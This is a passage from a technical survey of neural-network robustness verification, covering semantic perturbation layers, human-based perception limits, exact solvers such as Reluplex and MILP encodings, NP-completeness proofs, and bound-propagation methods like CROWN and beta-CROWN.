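Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were reasonable answers. On CIFAR-10, the corrections were 4 of 12 and 27 of 603. They report corrected false-positive rates of 12.86% for MNIST and about 5.7% for CIFAR-10, but their MNIST counts give 79 of 695, or 11.4%, which agrees with the 88.63% they report for true positives.

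The ensemble was unreliable on single images, missing 44 of the 79 reasonable answers on MNIST and 27 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. Its members may make the same mistakes, since they are all neural networks trained for the same datasets. Still, most counterexamples were real errors whichever way the researchers counted, so false positives do not account for most of the networks' failures.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a revised property. With E(x) for the labels that the ensemble accepts for the original picture, it requires

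f(x) ∈ E(x), and f(x′) ∈ E(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

This is an allowed-set condition of the kind described earlier, and the ensemble supplies the sets. If the ensemble accepts both "1" and "7" for a digit, the verifier has to find an altered version with a third label, and in one case it found an "8". On the MNIST network checked by hand, the false-positive rate fell to 3.22%, and the number of pictures proved robust rose from 294 to 307. Over all three MNIST networks and both radii, the number proved robust rose from 1,572 to 1,682, about 7%.

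If the ensemble wrongly accepts a label for the original picture, the network can use that label anywhere in the perturbation set and still satisfy the revised property, a risk the usual property doesn't have. The accepted labels also stay the same across the set, even where the digit has gradually become a different one.

### Ordinary changes that count as large

Moving a crisp white digit on a black background by one pixel hardly changes how it looks. But some pixels along the edge of each stroke change from black to white, so the l∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible. An l∞ perturbation set large enough to include the shifted digit therefore includes every image.

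A change in brightness is a less extreme case. Raising every pixel by 20 grey levels gives an l∞ distance of 20/255, so a perturbation set of that radius contains the brighter picture. It also contains every pattern of noise up to 20 levels, and the network would have to withstand all of them before a verifier could use the set to prove anything about brightness. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) make the same point about changes of viewpoint, where a large enough set may include the new view but also includes so much else that the proof fails.

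The alternative is to define the perturbation set by the transformation itself. This is done by adding a small layer in front of the trained network. The layer takes the strength of the transformation as input and outputs the altered picture, with the original picture built into its constants. An ordinary verifier can then check the combined network, which has only one or two inputs, each limited to a range. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced layers of this kind for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast, rotation and other changes. The ranges over which it could prove robustness were 100 to 1,000 times as large as those obtained by applying the same verifiers directly to pixel distances.

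For brightness, the layer adds one number b to every pixel, and the verifier considers every b between −β and β. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) does this for an aircraft's camera. For contrast, the layer changes each pixel x to μ + c(x − μ), where μ is a middle grey level and c is the strength. This is linear in c because x is fixed.

Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, do the same for blur with a tool called VeriS. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a small table of weights P, the kernel, sets the direction and length of the smear. If P ∗ x is the fully blurred picture, the front layer computes

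x + z(P ∗ x − x), for z between 0 and 1.

At z = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at z = 1 it is fully blurred. Both x and P ∗ x are fixed, so computing the picture from z takes a single linear layer, and the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands of pixel values.

The two-neuron network shows why it matters that the inputs change together. Suppose a transformation lowers x₁ by as much as it raises x₂, so that the front layer computes x₁ = −3z and x₂ = 3z. Then x₁ + x₂ is always 0 and x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so both neurons stay at zero, the margin stays at 2.5, and the label is A for every z. If the verifier has only the separate ranges, with x₁ between −3 and 0 and x₂ between 0 and 3, it must also consider the point (0, 3), where h₁ is 3, the margin is −0.5, and the label is B. The transformation never produces that point, so it is not a real counterexample.

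Duong and colleagues saw the same effect on real networks. They tested motion blur in three directions on three image classifiers from the verification competition, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem.

| Range of z | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

That makes 1,099 proofs out of 1,620 problems. When Duong and colleagues instead gave each pixel its own range, wide enough to cover the blur, the verifier proved none of the 1,620. It found a counterexample for every problem, but those images were not blurred versions of the original. The team concedes that tighter pixel ranges might have done somewhat better.

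Each proof covers only one direction and one length of blur, mixed with the sharp picture in varying proportions. At z = 0.5, the layer produces an even mixture of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, which is different from the picture a camera would take if it shook half as far. Covering every shake up to a given length would require encoding the kernel's length as well.

A problem with only one unknown can still be hard. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, divide the range of a brightness or colour change into smaller steps and predict how large a step the verifier can handle next. Within a 90-minute limit, their tool proved on average 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes, while earlier ways of splitting the range proved 73% in 58 minutes.

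Changes that move content around are harder to verify than changes that only alter pixel values, because the weights that mix neighbouring values depend on the strength z. Duong and colleagues tested such a change by stretching and compressing speech and heart recordings in time. Their front layer needed the absolute value |v|, which verifiers handle badly, so they replaced it with the exact equivalent ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). Verifiers could solve none of the time-stretching problems before this and a second simplification, and 49% afterwards. For blur and sound filters, they could solve 94%.

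### Moving the camera

A change of viewpoint moves content too, and in a way that depends on geometry. Durand and colleagues treat flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway, for which an exact formula connects any two views. The formula is called a homography. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel at horizontal position a (measured from the centre of the picture) takes its value from the position

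f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

in the original, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5° brings content from 8.7 pixels away to the centre.

Durand and colleagues turn this into a problem for a verifier as follows:

1. For each pixel in the new view, calculate which point of the original photograph it shows. The point usually falls between pixels, so average the nearest ones. The pixel's brightness is now a curve that depends on the camera angle.
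2. Sample the curve at several angles, and fit straight line segments below and above the samples.
3. Calculate the fastest rate at which the curve can change, and use it to find how far the curve could cross the lines between samples. Move the lines outwards by at least that much.
4. Pass the lines to the verifier, which checks every image whose pixels all lie between their lines at the same camera angle.

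Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had developed this method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* for changes within the picture plane, such as rotating a photograph on a table. Durand and colleagues extended it to perspective and applied it to classifiers from the verification competition, using 100 pictures from each dataset. The table gives the share of pictures that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust to every turn of up to 5° in one direction.

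| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning the picture in its own plane) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

On MNIST, the share for yaw was 76% at 1° and zero at 10°. The zeros for traffic signs are hard to interpret because the verifier timed out on 178 of those problems. Durand and colleagues add that these networks are known to be fragile even under small pixel changes. They also tried a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could prove it robust to 10-centimetre camera movements on 16% of test pictures, and to 1° rotations on 1%.

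Some of this weakness comes from how the test makes its pictures. Turning the camera brings into view parts of the scene that the original photograph did not record, and the main tests filled these with black. When Durand and colleagues filled them with a mirror image of the photograph instead, the proved share on CIFAR-10 at 2.5° of yaw rose from 34% to 42%, but the change made no difference on the traffic signs. The angles are also somewhat arbitrary for these datasets, because the researchers had to choose a focal length that gave reasonable-looking changes. For most camera movements, the method does not apply to scenes with depth, where near objects shift against far ones or hide them.

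### Setting the limit from human performance

A front layer needs a range for its input, but the mathematics does not determine whether that range should end at 1° or 10°. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the limit on human performance, arguing that a change that does not affect how well people recognise an object should not affect the classifier either.

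They first needed a scale on which to compare different transformations, because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening helps a dark photograph and spoils one that is already bright. They therefore used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an established measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original. Their measure of visual change is

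Δv = 1 − VIF,

and they set it to zero if the change is invisible according to a second measure or if it improves the picture. Most pictures therefore fall between 0, for no harmful change, and 1, for an image that has lost nearly all its information.

About 2,000 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, before the person chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight transformations of ImageNet photographs, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people labelled every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy dropped significantly. They did the same for consistency, which is how often people give the altered picture the same answer as the original.

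| Transformation | Δv limit for accuracy | Δv limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, the paper's text gives slightly different limits of 0.80 and 0.86. The limits hardly changed when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets of the pictures, so they can be reused for other pictures of the same kind. They do not apply to a different dataset. On the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy limit was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression.

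Each limit becomes a requirement that a program can check. For frost, a classifier's accuracy on altered pictures with Δv up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the shortfalls were small, such as the drop in accuracy from 99.57% to 99.07% for the standard network ResNet50 under frost. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, where one network went from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed. Consistency was also worth checking separately, because another CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its original answers.

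These limits allow changes that people can see, such as frost on a photograph, as long as the picture is still recognisable, whereas ε was meant to allow only changes that people cannot see. Recognisability is probably closer to what a driver or pilot needs. The limits also depend on the task, because telling cars from other things at a glance is easier than telling apart a hundred kinds of traffic sign.

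Hu and colleagues check their requirements by testing samples of altered pictures, not by proof. A verifier could use the same data if someone worked out how strong the frost or blur can be in each picture before Δv reaches the limit, and gave the front layer that range. But the limit describes an average. People's accuracy over many pictures may hold steady up to a Δv of 0.84 while a few of those pictures have already become unrecognisable, and a proof would require the network to keep its label on those as well. A range meant for proof should therefore stop short of the average limit, or come from people's answers to the particular picture being verified.

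## Exact proof by case analysis, and why it is hard

A ReLU neuron is on when the sum inside it is positive, and off, with an output of zero, when the sum is negative. An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network's formulas no longer contain a max, and every score is a linear expression in the inputs.

Finding the lowest margin for any one pattern is a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, so a verifier can decide local robustness exactly by solving one for each pattern.

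The two-neuron network has four patterns. The diagonals of the square around (0, 0) divide it into four triangles, one for each pattern. At radius 1, the results are:

| h₁ | h₂ | Part of the square | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| on | off | top | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| on | on | right | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5, wherever x₁ = 1 |

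The margin never falls below 0.5, so the property holds. Each neuron can reach 2, but only in a corner where the other outputs zero. Where both are on, x₂ cancels and the outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The same table gives the exact radius. With radius r in place of 1, the lowest margin is 2.5 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 1.25, so the network is robust at every radius below 1.25. At radius 1.3, the point (1.3, 0) is a counterexample because its margin is −0.1.

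The procedure is the same for larger networks, except that the verifier repeats the check for each rival class and the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical exact methods avoid checking most of them.

### Splitting into cases only when necessary

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over logical alternatives with a specialised solver for another subject, here arithmetic. The verifier gives the SMT solver a list of constraints that describe a counterexample, and the solver checks whether any values satisfy them all. The obvious way to encode a neuron is as two alternatives, one where it is on and its output equals its sum, and one where it is off and its output is zero. With n neurons, the solver may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations.

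Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put off these choices for as long as possible. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each neuron two variables, z for the sum inside it and h for its output, and at first ignore the rule that connects them.
2. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.
3. Look for a neuron where h is not equal to max(0, z), and change one of the two values to repair it. If the repair breaks a linear constraint, return to step 2.
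4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.
5. If the constraints in a case contradict each other, abandon that case and go back to an earlier split.

The search ends with a counterexample if every neuron obeys its rule, and with a proof if every case ends in a contradiction.

In the two-neuron network at radius 1.3, a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ to be at least 2.5 (counting a tie as a failure). Suppose the solver starts with every variable at zero and raises h₁ to 2.5. Now h₁ no longer matches z₁, so the solver raises z₁ to 2.5 as well by setting x₁ = 1.3 and x₂ = 1.2. This makes z₂ equal to 0.1, so the solver raises h₂ from zero to 0.1 to match. All the constraints now hold, and the solver has found the counterexample (1.3, 1.2), with a margin of −0.1, without having to split.

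At radius 1 no sequence of repairs can succeed, so the solver has to split. If the first neuron is off, the total is just h₂, which is at most 2, and the solver can finish this case without considering the second neuron's state. If the first neuron is on, a second split gives a total of h₁ or 2x₁, and neither can exceed 2. The proof takes three cases instead of four. The reduction is much greater in larger networks, because one contradiction can eliminate every combination of states for the neurons not yet split. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the rest.

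Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but its implementation used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) kept the late splitting but replaced the repair procedure with DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their rules and tries to reduce that total to zero. If Marabou has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. It can also divide the problem among several processors. For networks with at most ten inputs, the default way to divide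 it is to cut the input ranges into smaller pieces instead of splitting neurons.

### One switch for each undecided neuron

The other exact encoding is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The encoding also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum z. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write h = max(0, z) as these constraints:

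- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h to equal z. The third becomes h ≤ u, which already holds because z never exceeds u. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be zero, and the fourth holds because z is never below l.

For the first neuron of the example at radius 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the last two inequalities are h₁ ≤ 2a₁ and h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − a₁). With similar constraints for the second neuron, a MILP solver that minimises 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ returns 0.5, the same minimum as in the table.

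A neuron needs a switch only if it is unstable, which means its sum is positive at some points of the perturbation set and negative at others. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on and h = z, and if u is at most zero, the neuron is always off. In the two-neuron network, both sums stay between 0.2 and 1.4 within 0.3 of the input (0.8, 0), so both neurons are always on and the solver has no cases to consider. The margin there is 2.5 − 2x₁, which has a minimum of 0.3.

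Tight bounds also help with neurons that do need a switch. Katz and colleagues had tried this kind of encoding with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but used one very large constant M in place of each neuron's own bounds. Gurobi solved three of eight simple problems and ran out of time whenever it had to split, while Reluplex solved all eight. A MILP solver begins by letting the switches take fractional values, and a large constant then restricts the output very little. For example, when a neuron's input z is 0, its correct output is 0. With the switch a at 0.5, bounds of −2 and 2 allow an output of up to 1, but M = 1,000 allows up to 500.

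Tjeng and colleagues calculate the bounds in stages. They begin with interval arithmetic, which is fast but coarse, and solve slower linear programs only for neurons still undecided. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, at ε = 0.1, calculating the bounds took an average of 3.44 seconds per image, and the final search took 0.08 seconds. For at least half the images, the search explored no cases. When the team calculated the bounds over all valid images rather than only those in the perturbation set, the average total time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

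With this method they verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons. They also found the smallest input changes that alter the label 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex did. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still applies the encoding to smaller networks.

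### Why no method is fast on every network

Both encodings can still end up examining an enormous number of cases, and there is a theoretical reason to think that every exact method will sometimes be slow. The problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" quickly if it receives the right evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. ("Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

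For neural networks, the question is whether any input within given linear limits produces outputs that meet given linear conditions. The search for a counterexample has this form. Katz and colleagues showed that the question is hard by turning a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". An example is

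(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The translation takes four steps:

1. Make one network input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Replace "not x" with 1 − x.
3. For a clause with the three values p, q and r, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r). The result is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
4. Add up the results for all the clauses.

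The formula above has three clauses, so an assignment satisfies it exactly when the network outputs 3. Setting X₁ and X₂ to true produces this output. A fast method for deciding whether any such network can reach its target would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

One difficulty is that a network accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three values in any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that nobody can satisfy. The network therefore needs an extra part that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. For a tiny number t, Katz and colleagues added

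max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t)

for each input and required the result to lie between 0 and t. This was meant to allow only inputs within t of 0 or 1, but at x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so the test accepts 0.5 as well.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof, and they set out the details in an expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Their replacement requires

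max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½.

The left-hand side is the distance from x to ½, so only 0 and 1 pass.

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a "yes" is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a suitable input and running the network on it, but they had not shown that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the evidence instead. Given the pattern, the problem becomes a linear program, and a standard theorem guarantees that if it has a solution, it has one short enough to write down.

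Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when every weight and constant is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

The construction has since been used to test verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 competition problems made from random 3-SAT formulas, half of which can be satisfied. Because the makers know each answer in advance, they can tell when a verifier gets one wrong.

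NP-completeness means that no verifier can be both exact and fast on every network unless a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify. In a network built from a 3-SAT formula, each input ranges from 0 to 1, and every hidden neuron can be on or off. When inputs are limited to a small radius around a photograph, many neurons are stable, meaning that they stay on or stay off for all of those inputs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The difficulty comes from choosing the on and off states, so a network with 100,000 neurons, nearly all of them stable, can be easier to verify than one with 300 unstable neurons.

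A counterexample is short evidence that a network is not robust, but nobody knows of equally short evidence that exists for every robust network. Marabou can record its proof of robustness for a separate program to check, but the record contains every case Marabou examined.

### Run times on real networks

The first large test of exact verification was on ACAS Xu, the experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the right advisory for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to replace it. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The system's earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

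Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten requirements, six of which appear here.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Aircraft directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
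| Slower aircraft directly ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Aircraft sufficiently far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | not reported |

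The violation matched a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also revealed, and the team planned to retrain the network. Checking the first requirement took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns of a single network.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs of one network, and proof times rose steeply with the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an l∞ radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger radius lets more neurons switch between on and off, leaving more cases to check. Global robustness was harder still, because the second copy of the network squares the number of on-off patterns, and they could prove it only for small networks.

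ACAS Xu was still a benchmark in the 2026 competition, with 186 combinations of network and requirement. Ladner and colleagues note that the original times ran from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, tools had 116 seconds per problem, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. The 50-hour proof from 2017 took more than 1,500 times that limit. However, the hardware is not comparable, since ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on machines with graphics processors, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem within the limit.

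Some networks are still hard to verify exactly. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was designed to make proofs easier, using 10,000 pictures per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the same competition, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some stable neurons become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the network is written, not only on the function it computes. A verifier's speed depends heavily on how many neurons it can prove stable without splitting, and most of the work in the best tools of 2026 goes into calculating bounds that prove this.

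## Faster proof by bounding the scores and splitting only where needed

A verifier can prove local robustness by finding a positive lower bound on the margin, without computing the exact minimum. Verifiers find such a bound by over-approximation. They enclose the set of outputs the network can produce in a larger set that is easier to describe, then compute the lowest margin in that larger set. If this margin is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because the negative margin may come from outputs the network never produces.

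### Interval bounds

The simplest over-approximation gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. To find the lowest value of a neuron's sum, the verifier uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. To find the highest value, it does the reverse. It then applies ReLU to both ends to get the range of the neuron's output, and uses these output ranges to bound the next layer.

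In the two-neuron network at radius 1, both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2. The margin, 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, but the intervals only prove the bound of −1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The bound is too low because the two outputs reach 2 at different corners of the square, and intervals don't capture the outputs' dependence on the same inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows the same effect without a ReLU. Adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding their intervals gives −4 to 4.

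This kind of error can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of a tighter method for some of the inner layers, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 on one with six. Intervals work much better on networks trained to keep them tight.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs by describing each number in the network as a fixed centre plus multiples of some unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the example at radius 1, x₁ and x₂ can serve as the first two unknowns. Sums and differences stay exact, so adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cancels x₂.

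ReLU bends at zero, so an unstable neuron needs an approximation. If its sum z lies between l and u, its output lies in a sloping band with slope u/(u − l) and half-height −ul/(2(u − l)). With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope and the half-height are both 0.5. A new unknown e gives the position within the band:

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5e₁

h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5e₂

They add up to 1 + x₁ + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. Two tools in the verification competition, CORA and PyRAT, build on zonotopes, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

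The zonotope also allows h₁ + h₂ to be −1, which no pair of ReLU outputs can be, because the bottom of the band runs below zero. Linear relaxation, the method behind the verifiers DeepPoly and CROWN, avoids this by choosing the lines above and below the neuron separately:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The curve bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the curve.

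CROWN works backwards from the margin to the inputs:

1. Write the margin as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable output with one of its lines. To keep the result a lower bound, use the lower line if the output has a positive coefficient and the upper line if it has a negative one.
3. Substitute the formulas for the sums, which gives an expression in the outputs of the layer before.
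4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the lowest value of this expression in the perturbation set. For an l∞ radius, this is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

The procedure needs the lower and upper bounds l and u for every unstable neuron, and the verifier can find them by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

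In the example, the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4, or z/2 + 1. The sums z₁ and z₂ add up to 2x₁, so h₁ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 2. The margin is then at least 0.5 − x₁, whose lowest value in the square is −0.5. This bound is tighter than the −1.5 from intervals, but it is negative, so the verdict is still "unknown".

The methods also differ in the largest radius at which they can prove robustness. At radius r, intervals give a margin of at least 2.5 − 4r, which proves robustness up to r = 0.625. Linear relaxation gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 3r, which proves it up to about 0.83. The exact limit is 1.25.

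### Splitting the cases that remain

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. This is called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the case is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, with the neuron on in one and off in the other. Its output is then exactly z or exactly 0, so it no longer needs an approximation.
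3. Apply the same steps to both new cases.

If every case ends with a positive bound, the property holds. The verifier can stop early if it finds a counterexample in any case.

For the two-neuron network at radius 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| Case | The margin is at least | Lowest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on the first neuron |
| First off | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | finished |
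| First on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on the second neuron |
| First on, second on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | finished |
| First on, second off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | finished |

Three cases remain after the splits, and in each the margin is at least 0.5, so the network is robust. The exact solver in the previous section needed the same three cases, but each check here takes a few multiplications and additions instead of a search for values that satisfy a set of constraints.

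Splitting neurons would not have improved the interval bound. When both neurons are on, their intervals still run from 0 to 2, and the bound is still −1.5. A verifier that uses intervals has to split the input ranges instead. That can work for a network with five inputs, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, and halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split neurons.

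### The algorithm behind α,β-CROWN

Early branch-and-bound verifiers calculated each bound by solving a linear program, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead used CROWN's backward calculation, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications that GPUs do quickly. Its bounds are looser than the linear program's if the slopes α follow a fixed rule, so the verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each one in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof.

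In the two-neuron network, the slopes of the lower lines do not affect the bound on the lowest margin, because both outputs have negative coefficients and the bound uses only the upper lines. The slopes do affect the bound on the highest margin, which requires a lower bound on h₁ + h₂. Two lower lines with slope α give 2αx₁, which can be as low as −2α. A slope of 1 gives −2, while a slope of 0 gives the true minimum of 0.

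Xu and colleagues point out that adjusted slopes can give better bounds than a linear program, because better slopes in the early layers tighten l and u in the later ones, while the linear program keeps l and u fixed.

After a split, however, their backward calculation used the neuron's new formula but ignored the condition that came with it, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 when the first neuron is off. The lowest value could then come from an input outside the case. The calculation also could not detect when splits contradicted each other and left a case with no inputs. Xu and colleagues had to use a linear program to check for such cases, because the verifier would not be complete without that check.

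Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the conditions into the backward calculation. For each split they add the condition to the margin, multiplied by an adjustable number β that is zero or more. To see how this works, move the two-neuron example to the input (0.25, 0.25) with a radius of 0.75, so that x₁ and x₂ each run from −0.5 to 1. With the first neuron off and the second on, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ + x₂. Its lowest value in the square is 1, at (1, −0.5), but the first neuron is on at that point. Adding the condition gives

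2.5 − x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂).

Wherever the first neuron is off, x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the expression above the true margin. The expression's lowest value over the whole square is therefore a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1, the expression becomes 2.5 + 2x₂, and the bound rises from 1 to 1.5, which is the true minimum. With β = 2, the bound falls to 0.5, which is still valid but less useful. Gradient ascent can improve the multipliers, as it does the slopes.

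The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. At the input (0.5, 0) with a radius of 0.4, either neuron can be off, but not both, because their sums add up to 2x₁ and x₁ is at least 0.1. If the verifier considers the case where both are off and gives both conditions the same β, the expression becomes 2.5 + 2βx₁. Its lowest value is 2.5 + 0.2β, which rises without limit as β grows. Any input in this case would have a finite margin, so the case must be empty. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete.

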